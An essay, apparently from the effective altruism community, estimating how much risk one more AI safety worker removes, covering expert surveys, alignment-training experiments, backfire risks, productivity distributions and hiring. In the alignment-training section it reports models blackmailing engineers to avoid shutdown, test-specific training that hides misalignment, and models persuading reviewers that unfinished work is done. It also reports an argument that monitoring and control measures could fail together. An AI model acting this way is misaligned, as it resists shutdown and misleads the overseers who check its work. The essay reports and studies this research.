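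Turning that into an effect per doubling requires guessing how much total effort would grow after 2020. If it grew tenfold, the answers imply a cut of about 9% per doubling, and if it grew a hundredfold, about 5%. These figures fit the commenter's range surprisingly well, but the fit is not robust. The survey's medians were 10% and 25%, which imply cuts of 24% per doubling for tenfold growth and 13% for hundredfold. The survey also offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have pulled the estimates down.

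The May 2021 survey also suggests a fairly large effect. Of roughly 117 people invited, 44 replied, and their median answer was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse for lack of technical safety research. Respondents were asked to compare the real world with one in which ten thousand top researchers had worked on the problem for 200 years. That amounts to two million researcher-years, or nearly ten doublings from where the field probably stood in 2021. Spread evenly over ten doublings, 20 points is two points per doubling, four times the half-point in the earlier example of a 10% risk and a 5% cut. There is therefore some support for the microdoom model's assumption that an ideal field would remove 20 points, though most of it comes from people whose careers depend on safety work being useful.

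A broader group of experts also thinks much of the danger is avoidable. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They put the chance for AI systems pursuing unintended goals at about 17% if organisations carried on as they were, and at 9% if companies and governments took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%.

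Treating this near-halving as a value of r would be a mistake. The scenarios did not specify the measures, so each expert could imagine a different package, and whole governments and industries would have to carry them out. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a high estimate has more room to fall. Finally, a catastrophe that costs $100 billion is far less severe than an existential one, and pragmatic measures may fail to stop existential catastrophes in particular.

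### What alignment training has achieved

Experiments on AI systems provide another kind of evidence. Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing this behaviour from older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model.

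Researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to those in the test, but this only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model giving good ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This matched their best results with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

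Safety work does change models' behaviour, and some methods work far better than others. But training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without improving results on separate audits. Two teams could therefore do the same amount of work and report the same fall in blackmail, even if only one had made the model safer outside the test. Estimating r from test scores would count both teams' work as reducing risk.

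Other results are mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training, and found that the later training carried over better to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method. The effects of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning, and they did not extend to realistic tests. The experiments used different models and documents, so both findings may be right.

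Current models also still have everyday faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that play down problems and sometimes persuade reviewers that unfinished work is finished.

All of this concerns systems that people can still check. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about research at the Alignment Research Center, argues that methods for monitoring AI and preventing malicious behaviour could all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, because humans would no longer recognise such behaviour even when someone pointed it out. According to the essay, these failures are likely to be highly correlated, which would make the risk much harder to reduce. If three safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing and fail independently, all three will fail together less than 3% of the time. If they share a weakness, the chance that all three fail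 could be as high as 30%, and doubling the work on each safeguard would help little unless it fixed that weakness.

So someone can accept the progress on Claude and still think safety work is useless, if they believe this progress stops mattering once the danger becomes existential. The argument against this view is that the danger could come from systems only somewhat more capable than present ones, where current methods might still work, and that better detection could persuade governments to act before those methods fail. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that safety work is useless should halve r.

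A more useful study would measure whether methods developed on one generation of models reduce misbehaviour in the next, using tests that the developers had not seen. This would still not show whether companies will use the methods when competitors are close behind, or whether those companies would have found them anyway.

### How safety work could raise the risk

One participant in the discussion of the student's estimate thought it very hard to have no effect at all, because even worthless research distracts people. In this view, the hard part is making the effect positive. The effect might not be positive for several reasons.

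Safety research can make AI easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers and developers train it towards the chosen ones. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it helped turn erratic text predictors into popular products. Another participant believed that much past safety research had done harm by speeding up AI development, and that researchers should have done more theoretical work with no commercial use.

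In the forecasts from 2026, the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If speed itself causes the whole difference, and by-products of safety research make rapid progress five percentage points more likely, the chance of catastrophe rises by 0.4 points. In the earlier example, doubling the field lowered existential risk by half a point. The two figures are not directly comparable because they measure different risks, but a modest acceleration could cancel a good part of the benefit.

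Defenders reply that companies badly wanted models that follow instructions and would soon have found a way to get them. This is plausible, so commercially useful safety work may do less harm than its critics suppose, and also less good than its supporters suppose, since companies would presumably have discovered the benefits of the same research anyway.

The field might also draw people into building more powerful AI. One of the leaders surveyed in February 2026 complained that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the big AI companies. The leader did not object to this in itself but wanted the field to do more. One argument for such placements is that the companies are where safety methods get applied. Anthropic's own staff, for example, did the work on Claude. It is unknown how many trainees end up making models more capable who would not have done so otherwise.

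False reassurance is the danger with the clearest experimental support. A company that trained its model on near-copies of a safety test would see almost no misbehaviour on that test, and might release the model with too much confidence. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had used these dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did. However, safety researchers also found the problem, published it and developed better training.

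Finally, poor safety work can crowd out better work. The critic who worried about commercialisation also suspected, less confidently, that experiments on current models displace research on controlling far more capable ones. A defender can answer that someone good at training models may have no talent for theory, so without experiments they would often do no safety research at all. This defends individual researchers better than it defends funders, who can choose which kind of researcher to support.

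A simple way to include all this, suggested in the 2026 estimate, is to weigh the chance that safety work lowers the risk against the chance that it raises it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is 9% minus 1%, or 8%. If the chances are 60% and 40%, it is only 2%. With a 10% risk and 1,100 workers, one more person removes 13 microdooms if the work is certain to help, 10.5 at 90/10 (about a fifth less) and 2.6 at 60/40 (about four fifths less).

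These calculations assume that the harm would be as large as the benefit. If the work instead had a 10% chance of raising the risk by 90%, the expected benefit would be zero.

The meaning of the 40% also matters. It might be the chance that the whole field does harm, in which case a newcomer can do little about it except stay away. Or it might mean that four projects in ten do harm. A newcomer who could recognise and refuse half of the harmful ones would then be choosing from six good projects and two bad ones, and the expected cut would rise from 2% to 5%. Recognising harmful projects would therefore help more than doubling one's output. The critic similarly advised against starting a career in AI safety without a theory of why past work had done harm and a plan for avoiding it.

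The research organisation Rethink Priorities has a model for comparing spending across causes that separates the chance of having no effect from the chance of doing harm. For a small project on AI misalignment, its default settings reportedly give a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. The project therefore has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good. Donors who mind causing harm more than wasting money would value the project even less.

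### Policy and advocacy

The formulas apply a single r to everyone in the field, from people who study the inner workings of AI models to lobbyists, though it could easily differ between them. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. A new safety technique lowers the risk only once a developer adopts it, whereas a law requiring an existing technique could lower the risk without new research.

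Some leaders in the field seem to think the next person should go into policy. Respondents to the February 2026 survey could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen. The respondents already share many assumptions, and the ranking doesn't include an estimate of how much risk any of the work removes.

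Separating technical from non-technical work would change the arithmetic, because each has its own r and its own headcount. The 2025 count found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. As an illustration, assume that doubling only the technical side would cut a 10% risk by 2%, and doubling only the non-technical side would cut it by 4%. One more technical worker would then remove 4.8 microdooms, and one more non-technical worker would remove 11.5. The pooled formula would give 7.9 for either worker, assuming that doubling both sides cuts the risk by 6%.

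The 2026 forecasts allow a rougher but more direct calculation for campaigns to slow AI down. Suppose that 100 campaigners made rapid progress one percentage point less likely, and again that speed causes the whole eight-point difference in risk. The chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would fall by 0.08 points, which is eight in a million per campaigner. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 ratio suggests, each campaigner would remove about two microdooms. The one percentage point is a guess, and the result is proportional to it.

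The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Campaigners can't take full credit for such restrictions, because events would lead governments to adopt some of them without any extra campaigning. Advocacy can also backfire in its own ways. Public alarm about AI might push governments into badly designed rules, or convince them that the technology is so powerful that they must race to build it first.

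## Why the average worker is not the typical worker

The formulas so far give the effect of one more average worker, but few workers may be anywhere near average. Adult heights cluster around their mean, so the tallest 1% of people account for barely more than 1% of total height. But the richest 1% of American households held 34% of the country's wealth in 2010, according to *How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd.

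A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total. Its mean can be far above its median, the value that half the group exceeds, in which case most of the group is below average.

Log-normal distributions, which arise when many independent factors multiply together, vary widely in how much of the total is concentrated at the top. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *How much does performance differ between people?*, one commenter simulated several and found that the top 1% held between 1.02% and 9.5% of the total, depending on the spread. Estimating how far the average worker is from the typical one therefore requires knowing what share of the total the people at the top hold.

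### When a tenth of the people do nearly all the good

The author of the microdoom models assumed a very large share. In the model that divides a 10-point reduction in risk unequally among 350 workers, a tenth of them produce 90% of the effect. The model gives these contributions:

| Position in the field | Microdooms |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| 30th percentile | 20 |
| Median | 31 |
| 70th percentile | 61 |
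| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is nine times the median, and more than nine workers in ten fall below it.

The figure of 286 is the field's total divided by its number of workers, not the effect of adding one more worker. Changing the ideal size of the field doesn't change the model's percentiles, because the model only divides up what existing workers have already achieved.

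The contributions follow a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for heavy tails. If a fraction p of the field does better than a given worker, that worker contributes

m · p^(−1/α)

where m is the smallest contribution anyone makes and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. Half the field does better than the median worker and a tenth does better than the worker at the 90th percentile, so moving from one to the other divides p by five and multiplies the contribution by 5^(1/α). In the table it rises from 31 to 269. That makes 1/α equal to ln(269/31) / ln 5, or about 1.34, and α about 0.74.

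When α is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite. As the group grows, its best member's contribution grows faster than the headcount, so the average keeps rising. On this curve, 35 workers would average about 110 microdooms, 350 about 285, and 3,500 about 670. The median would be 31 in each case. Real contributions can't be infinite, so they must have an upper limit, and the mean depends heavily on that limit.

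The average also depends on very few people. If 350 workers were spaced evenly along the curve, the best one would account for about 32,000 microdooms, a third of the field's total, and the top three for more than half. Without the best worker, the average for everyone else would be about 195 microdooms.

Quite different distributions can fit the rule that a tenth of the people do 90% of the work. The published percentiles put the top tenth's share at about 85%. A standard Pareto distribution for a very large group, with exactly 90% in the top tenth, has a tail index of about 1.05 and therefore a finite mean. If that mean were also 286, the median would be 25, not far from the model's 31, but the 90th percentile would be 118 instead of 269. The model is therefore more informative about the typical worker than about the most productive ones.

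### How unequal research output is

The author chose the 90% figure without data from AI safety, but people have measured how unequal output is in other fields of research for a century. In the 1980s, the most productive fifth of tenured staff at Norwegian universities wrote about half of all publications, and the less productive half wrote about 15%. Output was about equally unequal in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reports that the top 1% of scientists in Poland have produced about 10% of the national output over three decades, and the top 10% about half.

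The table sets the Polish figures beside others that Daniel and Todd collected and beside the microdoom model.

| What is shared out | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, among scientists with long careers | 24% | 4% |
| Citations, among scientists with long careers | 34% | 7% |
| Output of Polish scientists | about 50% | about 10% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among well-cited scientists | 51% | 26% |
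| Founders' equity in start-ups backed by Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
| Risk reduction in the microdoom model | 85–90% | over 50% |

Output is spread far more unequally among workers in the model than in any of the measures of research, and the model is closer to start-ups. The less productive half of workers achieves about 3% of the total in the model, compared with 15% in Norway.

The estimate for the typical worker depends heavily on how much workers differ. If the field's 350 workers had the same mean of 286 microdooms but differed only as much as long-serving scientists do in citations, the median would be about 196 instead of 31. The average worker would then outperform two thirds of the field instead of nine tenths.

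This may be too equal, because the citation figures leave out scientists with short careers, many of whom published very little. Daniel and Todd also found that the same quantity tends to be more concentrated in more selective groups, and AI safety organisations are very selective. But no figure in the research data is close to 90%.

### What publications leave out

Microdooms measure how much someone reduces risk, which can differ from how much they publish. Someone who persuades a company to adopt an existing safety method may lower the risk without publishing anything, while a prolific researcher may write about systems that nobody will build. Safety workers may also be lobbyists or office managers rather than researchers.

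Citations come closer to measuring influence, but they exaggerate differences in ability. Kwiek and Roszka point out that citations also depend on the author's reputation and the journal's prestige. One participant in the forum discussion observed that citations are also close to a winner-takes-most market, since people cite the same paper even if it is only slightly better than the next one. Another asked whether a funder should pay the best scientist a thousand times more for a thousand more citations. The funder clearly shouldn't if the second-best scientist would have done nearly the same work.

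Dividing credit among individuals is artificial, because a star researcher may depend on engineers who run the experiments and a manager who keeps the group funded. If the researcher's output would fall by a third without these colleagues, the colleagues have done more good than a ranking by papers would suggest.

Contributions to safety can also be negative, unlike publication counts. If some projects raise the risk, they cancel part of the good that others do. This shrinks the net total and raises the best workers' share of it, possibly beyond 100%. Contributions in a field with harmful projects could therefore be more concentrated than any publication count can show.

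People who have tried to judge the value of safety work directly see large differences. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare the funder's larger AI safety grants from 2018. Many of them assigned most of the value to a single grant, though the distribution was somewhat flatter than a power law. They broadly agreed that several grants were close to worthless, but disagreed about whether any had done harm.

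These judgements are unreliable. When the same person valued the same grant by two methods, the two ranges often failed to overlap. Sempere had found a similar problem in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), in which six researchers valued 15 documents. Someone discussing that exercise pointed out that one rater's values spanned about five orders of magnitude and another's more than twelve. People evidently agree that some work matters vastly more than other work, but they disagree about how much more.

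One participant in the grants experiment also guessed that a year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, lowers existential risk by 0.03%. If that means percentage points, it is 300 microdooms a year. At that rate, Christiano would need about a century to reach the 32,000 microdooms of the best worker on the Pareto curve. This is a single guess, but it is another reason to suspect the curve is too steep at the top.

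### Which figure a newcomer should use

The 2022 table of career values used the mean. Its author conceded that most of the impact might well come from a small fraction of researchers, but argued that people who have not yet entered the field may have no idea where they will rank. They should therefore think of themselves as a random draw from the field, which has an expected value equal to the mean. They can reconsider once they learn more.

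A critic replied that people already know a good deal about their likely impact. Someone with published research and a place on a top doctoral programme has a much higher expected impact than someone without, and the critic thought this difference might matter more than how large or neglected the problem is. The table's author partly agreed and added that people might get strong indications just from reviewing their own suitability.

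Neither of the two thinks a newcomer should use the median. The median is the better forecast of what a random worker will achieve, but someone who wants to reduce risk as much as possible should also count the small chance of achieving a great deal. In the forum discussion, Daniel made a similar argument that when results are very unequal, funders can do better with a lottery among all applicants than with a selection method biased towards typical people, because the lottery's expected result is the mean. The two disagree over how much a person can know in advance, and so over whose mean to use.

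Large differences in workers' past results don't by themselves show that their prospects differed. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) gives the example of a lottery, where results are very unequal although every ticket had the same chance. Similarly, if one unforeseeable discovery eventually makes AI safe, the researcher who makes it will look thousands of times more productive than colleagues who had equally good prospects.

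In science, however, track record predicts later work. *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2023) traced 2,326 Polish full professors back through their careers. Of those who had been in the most productive fifth as assistant professors, 52.6% were still in the top fifth as associate professors, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Moves from the bottom fifth to the top were very rare. Some of this persistence may come from the grants and attention that early success brings, but newcomers can use the pattern to predict their own output whatever its cause.

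The predictions are much better than chance but still unreliable. Daniel and Todd describe a model by Sinatra and colleagues, fitted to 2,887 physicists, in which a paper's citations equal its author's ability multiplied by luck. Luck matters more than ability for any one paper, but it largely averages out over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated each physicist's ability from their first 20 papers and used it to forecast a standard citation score. For about 40% of those who went on to write more than 70 papers, the forecast missed by more than two standard deviations. The method is also slow. It counts citations ten years after publication, so judging someone on their first six years of work takes sixteen years.

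A newcomer to AI safety rarely has 20 papers, and the field may change too fast for old papers to be a good guide to future impact. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) traced more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who stuck to their old topics published more papers but had less impact, and previously successful scientists were slower to adapt. Likewise, someone with an excellent record in one kind of safety research might go on to publish many more papers on a problem that no longer matters.

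Seniority is a cruder guide to output. The student who estimated the value of a safety career in 2026 assumed that a graduate produces 30% as much as the average researcher for two years, 70% for the next two, and 80% after that. On those assumptions, a graduate's first 3.6 years equal 1.7 years of an average researcher's work. The 30% comes from the Norwegian data, in which the less productive half of the staff wrote 15% of the publications, or 30% of the average per person. But those staff all had tenure, so the figure describes unproductive professors, and nobody has shown that it fits beginners.

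### Learning that one is not at the top

Suppose someone is about to join a field of 1,100 people, where one more average worker removes 16 microdooms under the logarithmic model. With no information about their ability, they have a 10% chance of being in the top tenth, but they then learn for certain that they won't be.

If the top tenth of workers produces 85% of the effect, as in the microdoom model's percentiles, the other 90% of workers produce 15%. They contribute a sixth as much per person as the overall average, so the expected contribution of a newcomer outside the top tenth falls from 16 microdooms to 2.7. If safety workers' contributions vary only as much as scientists' citations do, the other 90% produce 66% of the effect, and the newcomer's expected contribution falls to about 12 microdooms.

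Nobody gets such definite news, so a more realistic case is an application to a training programme. A programme with very accurate selection might admit 55% of the people who would end up in the top tenth and only 5% of everyone else. Rejection would then lower an applicant's chance of being in the top tenth from 10% to 5%, and admission would raise it to 55%. The table gives the expected contribution in microdooms for each case.

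| What the newcomer knows | Chance of being in the top tenth | Microdoom model | Spread like citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly not in the top tenth | 0% | 2.7 | 12 |
| The programme rejected them | 5% | 9.3 | 14 |
| Nothing | 10% | 16 | 16 |
| The programme admitted them | 55% | 76 | 35 |

On the microdoom model, a rejected applicant should still expect to contribute more than half as much as an average worker, because even this programme rejects nearly half of the future stars. Most of that expected contribution comes from the 5% chance that the applicant is one of them. That chance is much lower for an applicant whom several independent programmes have rejected.

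The estimate for a typical worker also depends on the average it starts from. In a field of 2,000 people, the per-doubling model with a 10% risk and a 5% cut gives an average of 3.6 microdooms per newcomer. Someone certain to be outside the top tenth would remove 0.6 on the steep curve and 2.6 on the flatter one. On the steep curve, then, the claim that every additional professional removes at least one microdoom can be false for most recruits even though it holds for the average one.

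## What a hire is worth to an employer, and who would be hired instead

The formulas so far assume that the field grows by one person when someone takes a job in AI safety. But it may not grow at all if the employer would otherwise have hired someone else. In that case, the new hire adds only the value of doing the job better than the other person would have, plus the value of whatever that person does instead.

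In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd stood by this replaceability argument but apologised for having presented it too simply. Some readers had concluded that a job at a good charity achieves almost nothing, and he feared this had put people off such jobs. The argument shows that a worker's effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. The worker can still make a difference because the employer may find nobody else at that salary, the chosen candidate is probably better than the next one, and the next one is free to do something useful elsewhere.

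### Following the chain

Suppose a safety research group offers Ana a job in which she would remove 10 microdooms. Its second choice, Ben, would remove 8. If Ana accepts, Ben takes a job at a policy institute that Carla would have had. Carla then takes a job at a training programme that could not otherwise have filled it.

| Post | If Ana accepts | If Ana declines |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | Ana, 10 | Ben, 8 |
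| Policy institute | Ben, 7 | Carla, 6 |
| Training programme | Carla, 4 | nobody, 0 |
| Total microdooms | 21 | 14 |

Ana adds 7 microdooms. The figure would be 10 if we counted only her own work, and 2 if we compared her only with Ben. If the training programme had no vacancy and Carla took an ordinary software job, Ana would add 3.

Most of the difference depends on where the chain ends. If it ends in a post that would have stayed empty, the field gains a person, and the marginal contribution from the earlier formulas is roughly the right estimate. If the number of posts is fixed, each arrival displaces someone from the field at the end of the chain, and the field gains only a better match between people and jobs.

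The chain of job moves can also lead to a different cause. Ben might care most about farm animals and go to work for them, in which case Ana has lowered AI risk by only 2 microdooms. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if only a tenth of the community shares a person's priorities, the later moves in a long chain might be worth about a tenth of their apparent value to that person. A commenter replied that people who apply for a job in one cause usually have a next-best option in the same cause. That is plausible for a specialist in AI safety research, but less so for an office manager.

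A large donor is harder to replace than an employee, because few people give away 30% of their income. In 2015, Todd still accepted this as a reason to earn to give, but considered it relatively weak. Donations can also displace each other. If one donor fills a group's budget gap, other donors may give to something else, which the first donor may consider less important.

### How good the second choice is

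80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated random applicants to test the common assumption that when hundreds apply for a post, the runner-up must be nearly as good as the winner. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks to about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grows, so losing the best one is only a modest setback.

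If ability is log-normally distributed with a spread parameter σ above 0.4, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up widens as more people apply, so the person hired for a more competitive post is harder to replace. A bigger pool contains more good runners-up, which narrows the gap, but it is also more likely to contain somebody exceptional, which widens it. These two effects cancel when σ is 0.4.

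This is true of the absolute gap, but the runner-up's output as a share of the winner's rises as the pool grows. The table gives the average share for a log-normal distribution with σ = 1, first for an employer who judges applicants perfectly and then for one whose assessments explain only a quarter of the variation in log ability.

| Applicants | Perfect judgement | Assessments explain a quarter |
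|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 78% |
| 100 | 73% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 87% |

The Pareto curve in the microdoom model has a much heavier tail. Under it, if employers judged applicants perfectly, their second choice would achieve about 43% as much as their first on average, however many people applied.

No employer judges perfectly, and its first choice is better than its second only because of differences it can detect before hiring. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of admissions to the MATS training programme, reports that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the people admitted, who were all fairly strong, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Employers can also learn more from interviews and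 trial work. Still, the right-hand column is probably closer to real hiring than the middle one.

Recruiters have different impressions of how much better their first choice is than their second. One person with more than six years of hiring experience at an effective altruism organisation could not remember a round in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable, and guessed that the best might often be twice as valuable as the next. In many rounds the gap was so large that the organisation hired nobody when it couldn't get its first choice. Another recruiter, who mostly filled operations jobs, usually chose somewhat arbitrarily between several good people. A sceptic pointed out that employers never deliberately hire their second choice, so they don't find out whether they were right about the gap.

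Someone who gets the last of several posts is much easier to replace. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth-best and eleventh-best applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and waitlisted about 63 more people, so a participant near the cut-off was probably little better than the person who would have taken their place.

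Applicants for a job may also differ less in ability than the simulation assumes. People who would do the job very badly rarely apply, and the most talented are often looking for more senior jobs.

### What employers say a hire is worth

Leaders of effective altruism organisations have estimated the monetary value of their staff several times. For 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), they said how much money they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for a further three years.

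In 2018, 80,000 Hours put nearly the same question to a partly overlapping group, mostly at a leaders' forum in California, and published the results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). This time the hire would have "to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Eighteen people also said how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community immediately. In one version, that person could get a job in technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group.

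In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of the movement, and asked three questions about a junior and a senior hire. Respondents first imagined a typical hiring round and said how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. They then said how much would make up for leaving the post unfilled. Finally, they said how much the whole community would need to receive in place of a new member with the lifetime potential of a typical hire.

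| What the money compensates for | Answers | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can employ a recent hire for three years (2017) | 23–24 | $250,000 (median) | $1 million (median) |
| Nobody can employ a recent hire for three years (2018) | 26–27 | $450,000 (median) | $3 million (median) |
| Getting the second choice instead of the first (2024) | up to 25 | $88,737 (mean) | $455,278 (mean) |
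| Leaving the post unfilled (2024) | up to 25 | $272,222 (mean) | $1.45 million (mean) |
| Losing a potential member for life (2024) | up to 25 | $2.04 million (mean) | $7.31 million (mean) |

For the AI safety researcher in 2018, the median was $2.5 million and the mean $3.3 million.

For somebody with a job offer, the relevant figure is the gap in value between the employer's first and second choices, because if they decline, the employer will probably hire the second. The much larger figures from 2017 and 2018 are more relevant to people who already have such a job and are thinking of quitting, though even they would normally go on working for someone else. The lifetime figures are relevant to people who recruit new members, as is the figure for the AI safety researcher, since the question was about adding a person the community would otherwise lack.

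The 2024 figure for a junior hire, $88,737, is only about $30,000 a year when spread over three years in the post. Taken at face value, this implies that a first choice who could donate more than that to the same employer should turn down the job and donate instead. But this calculation leaves out what the second choice would do elsewhere if the first choice took the job, which can be most of the benefit, as it was for Ana.

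The 2024 averages also imply that, compared with leaving the post empty, the second choice is worth about two thirds as much as the first. This is close to the simulated figures for output, but the respondents may have subtracted the cost of managing each hire. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives an invented example in which each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. One candidate produces $150,000 of value and another $110,000. After subtracting the manager's time, the first is worth $50,000 and the second $10,000, although the second produces nearly three quarters as much. If the respondents did subtract such costs, the second choice probably produces more than two thirds as much as the first.

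### How far to trust the figures

The answers varied widely. In 2018, the middle 80% ranged from $60,000 to $3.2 million for a junior hire, from $380,000 to $20 million for a senior hire, and from $350,000 to $8.2 million for the AI safety researcher. The 2024 answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Some of this variation may be real, since employers differ, but a few very high answers pull the mean far above the typical answer. In 2018, the mean for a junior hire was $1.05 million, more than twice the median. Rethink Priorities emphasised means in 2024 because they better capture the total value of many hires, but warned that they can greatly exceed the value of a typical hire.

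Most respondents also answered quickly. 80,000 Hours had the impression that people spent a couple of minutes on the valuations, and in 2017 many answered one of the harder questions with 1/x instead of x. Respondents at the 2024 forum had half an hour for the entire survey. Some respondents said afterwards that the questions were too difficult, and Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the results might partly reflect confusion.

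Several biases probably push the figures up. Leaders may overrate their own organisation's work. They can picture losing a colleague more easily than the adjustments that would follow or the uses of a large donation. They may also forget that a departure frees the manager's time. Other biases push the figures down. Leaders may avoid saying that money is worth little compared with staff, because this could discourage donors, and they may overlook the chance that a junior employee becomes a valuable manager years later.

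Measuring an employee's value in donations can also mislead. An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for another donation, so it will ask for a great deal before giving up an employee. A high figure may therefore reflect how little it values extra money rather than how highly it values the employee. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to a poorer group, but 80,000 Hours suspected that they often didn't. The question about the AI safety researcher is also ambiguous. Some people may have assumed that the money would come from Open Philanthropy's budget for the long-term future that year, and others that it would come from the funder's least valuable grants, perhaps to global health decades later.

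A critic raised a different objection to the lifetime figures, dividing them by the value of a first-choice hire over the second choice to see how many jobs a recruit would need to fill to match them. The averages in the table give 23 junior jobs or 16 senior ones. At three years per junior job and ten per senior job, that would take 69 or 160 years.

One of the researchers behind the survey replied that a recruit's value should be compared with the value of filling a post rather than leaving it empty. On that basis, a recruit is worth about five filled posts, which is a believable number for one career. The critic answered that employers usually have another candidate, so respondents were probably overestimating the value of more people relative to more money. If recruits repeatedly fill posts that would have stayed empty, or push others into such posts, dividing by the value of a filled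 post is right. If they mostly compete for a fixed number of jobs, the critic is right and the lifetime figures are several times too high.

80,000 Hours recommends against relying on its figures for career decisions. It thinks mistakes are likely, and even accurate figures would mean different things depending on whether they reflect exceptional staff, plentiful money or the cost of hiring again. It still takes the answers as evidence that leaders of these organisations value recent hires very highly, plausibly above a six-figure donation every year. Nobody has checked the leaders' valuations against what the hires, or the candidates they beat, went on to achieve.

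### Why employers who prize their staff hire slowly

These organisations turn away qualified applicants even though they say an extra employee is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) explains that the survey asked employers to value people who had already succeeded in the job. An employer deciding whether to advertise a post still faces the upfront costs it has already paid for existing staff, and it doesn't know whether the new person will work out.

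The difference can be large, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a successful junior hire is worth $450,000 over three years, a search uses $100,000 of senior staff time, and one new hire in three does badly and costs the organisation $150,000. Starting a search is then worth, on average, two thirds of $450,000, minus a third of $150,000, minus $100,000, which comes to $150,000. The same employer could refuse $400,000 to part with a proven employee and still decide that its managers should spend their time on something other than searching for another.

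Managers can take on only a limited number of new people at once. Most of the groups surveyed had fewer than 30 staff, and growing quickly makes a small team harder to coordinate. An organisation of 20 that doesn't want to grow by more than a fifth in a year has four places to fill. It will pay a lot to get better people into those four places, but will turn away a fifth applicant even if they are good.

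Employers also need time to learn whether they can trust a new hire. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, it usually could not tell who suited the job until about two months into an in-person trial. A bad hire can demoralise colleagues and undo the work of several good hires, so managers may prefer to wait even when the average hire would be worth having.

In response, a forum commenter argued that if search, training and mistakes are so expensive, someone with a new offer should use a lower figure than the survey's, because most of those costs still lie ahead. That would make earning to give look better. The person who wrote the survey question conceded that asking about past hires was probably a mistake. He estimated that an employer has incurred about half of the costs by the time it makes an offer, and added that a donor whose money funds new posts imposes the same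 costs. The commenter replied that organisations already growing as fast as they can manage would not spend extra donations on hiring. Both points seem right. Hiring costs reduce the value of taking a new job, and also of donating to an organisation that would use the money to recruit.

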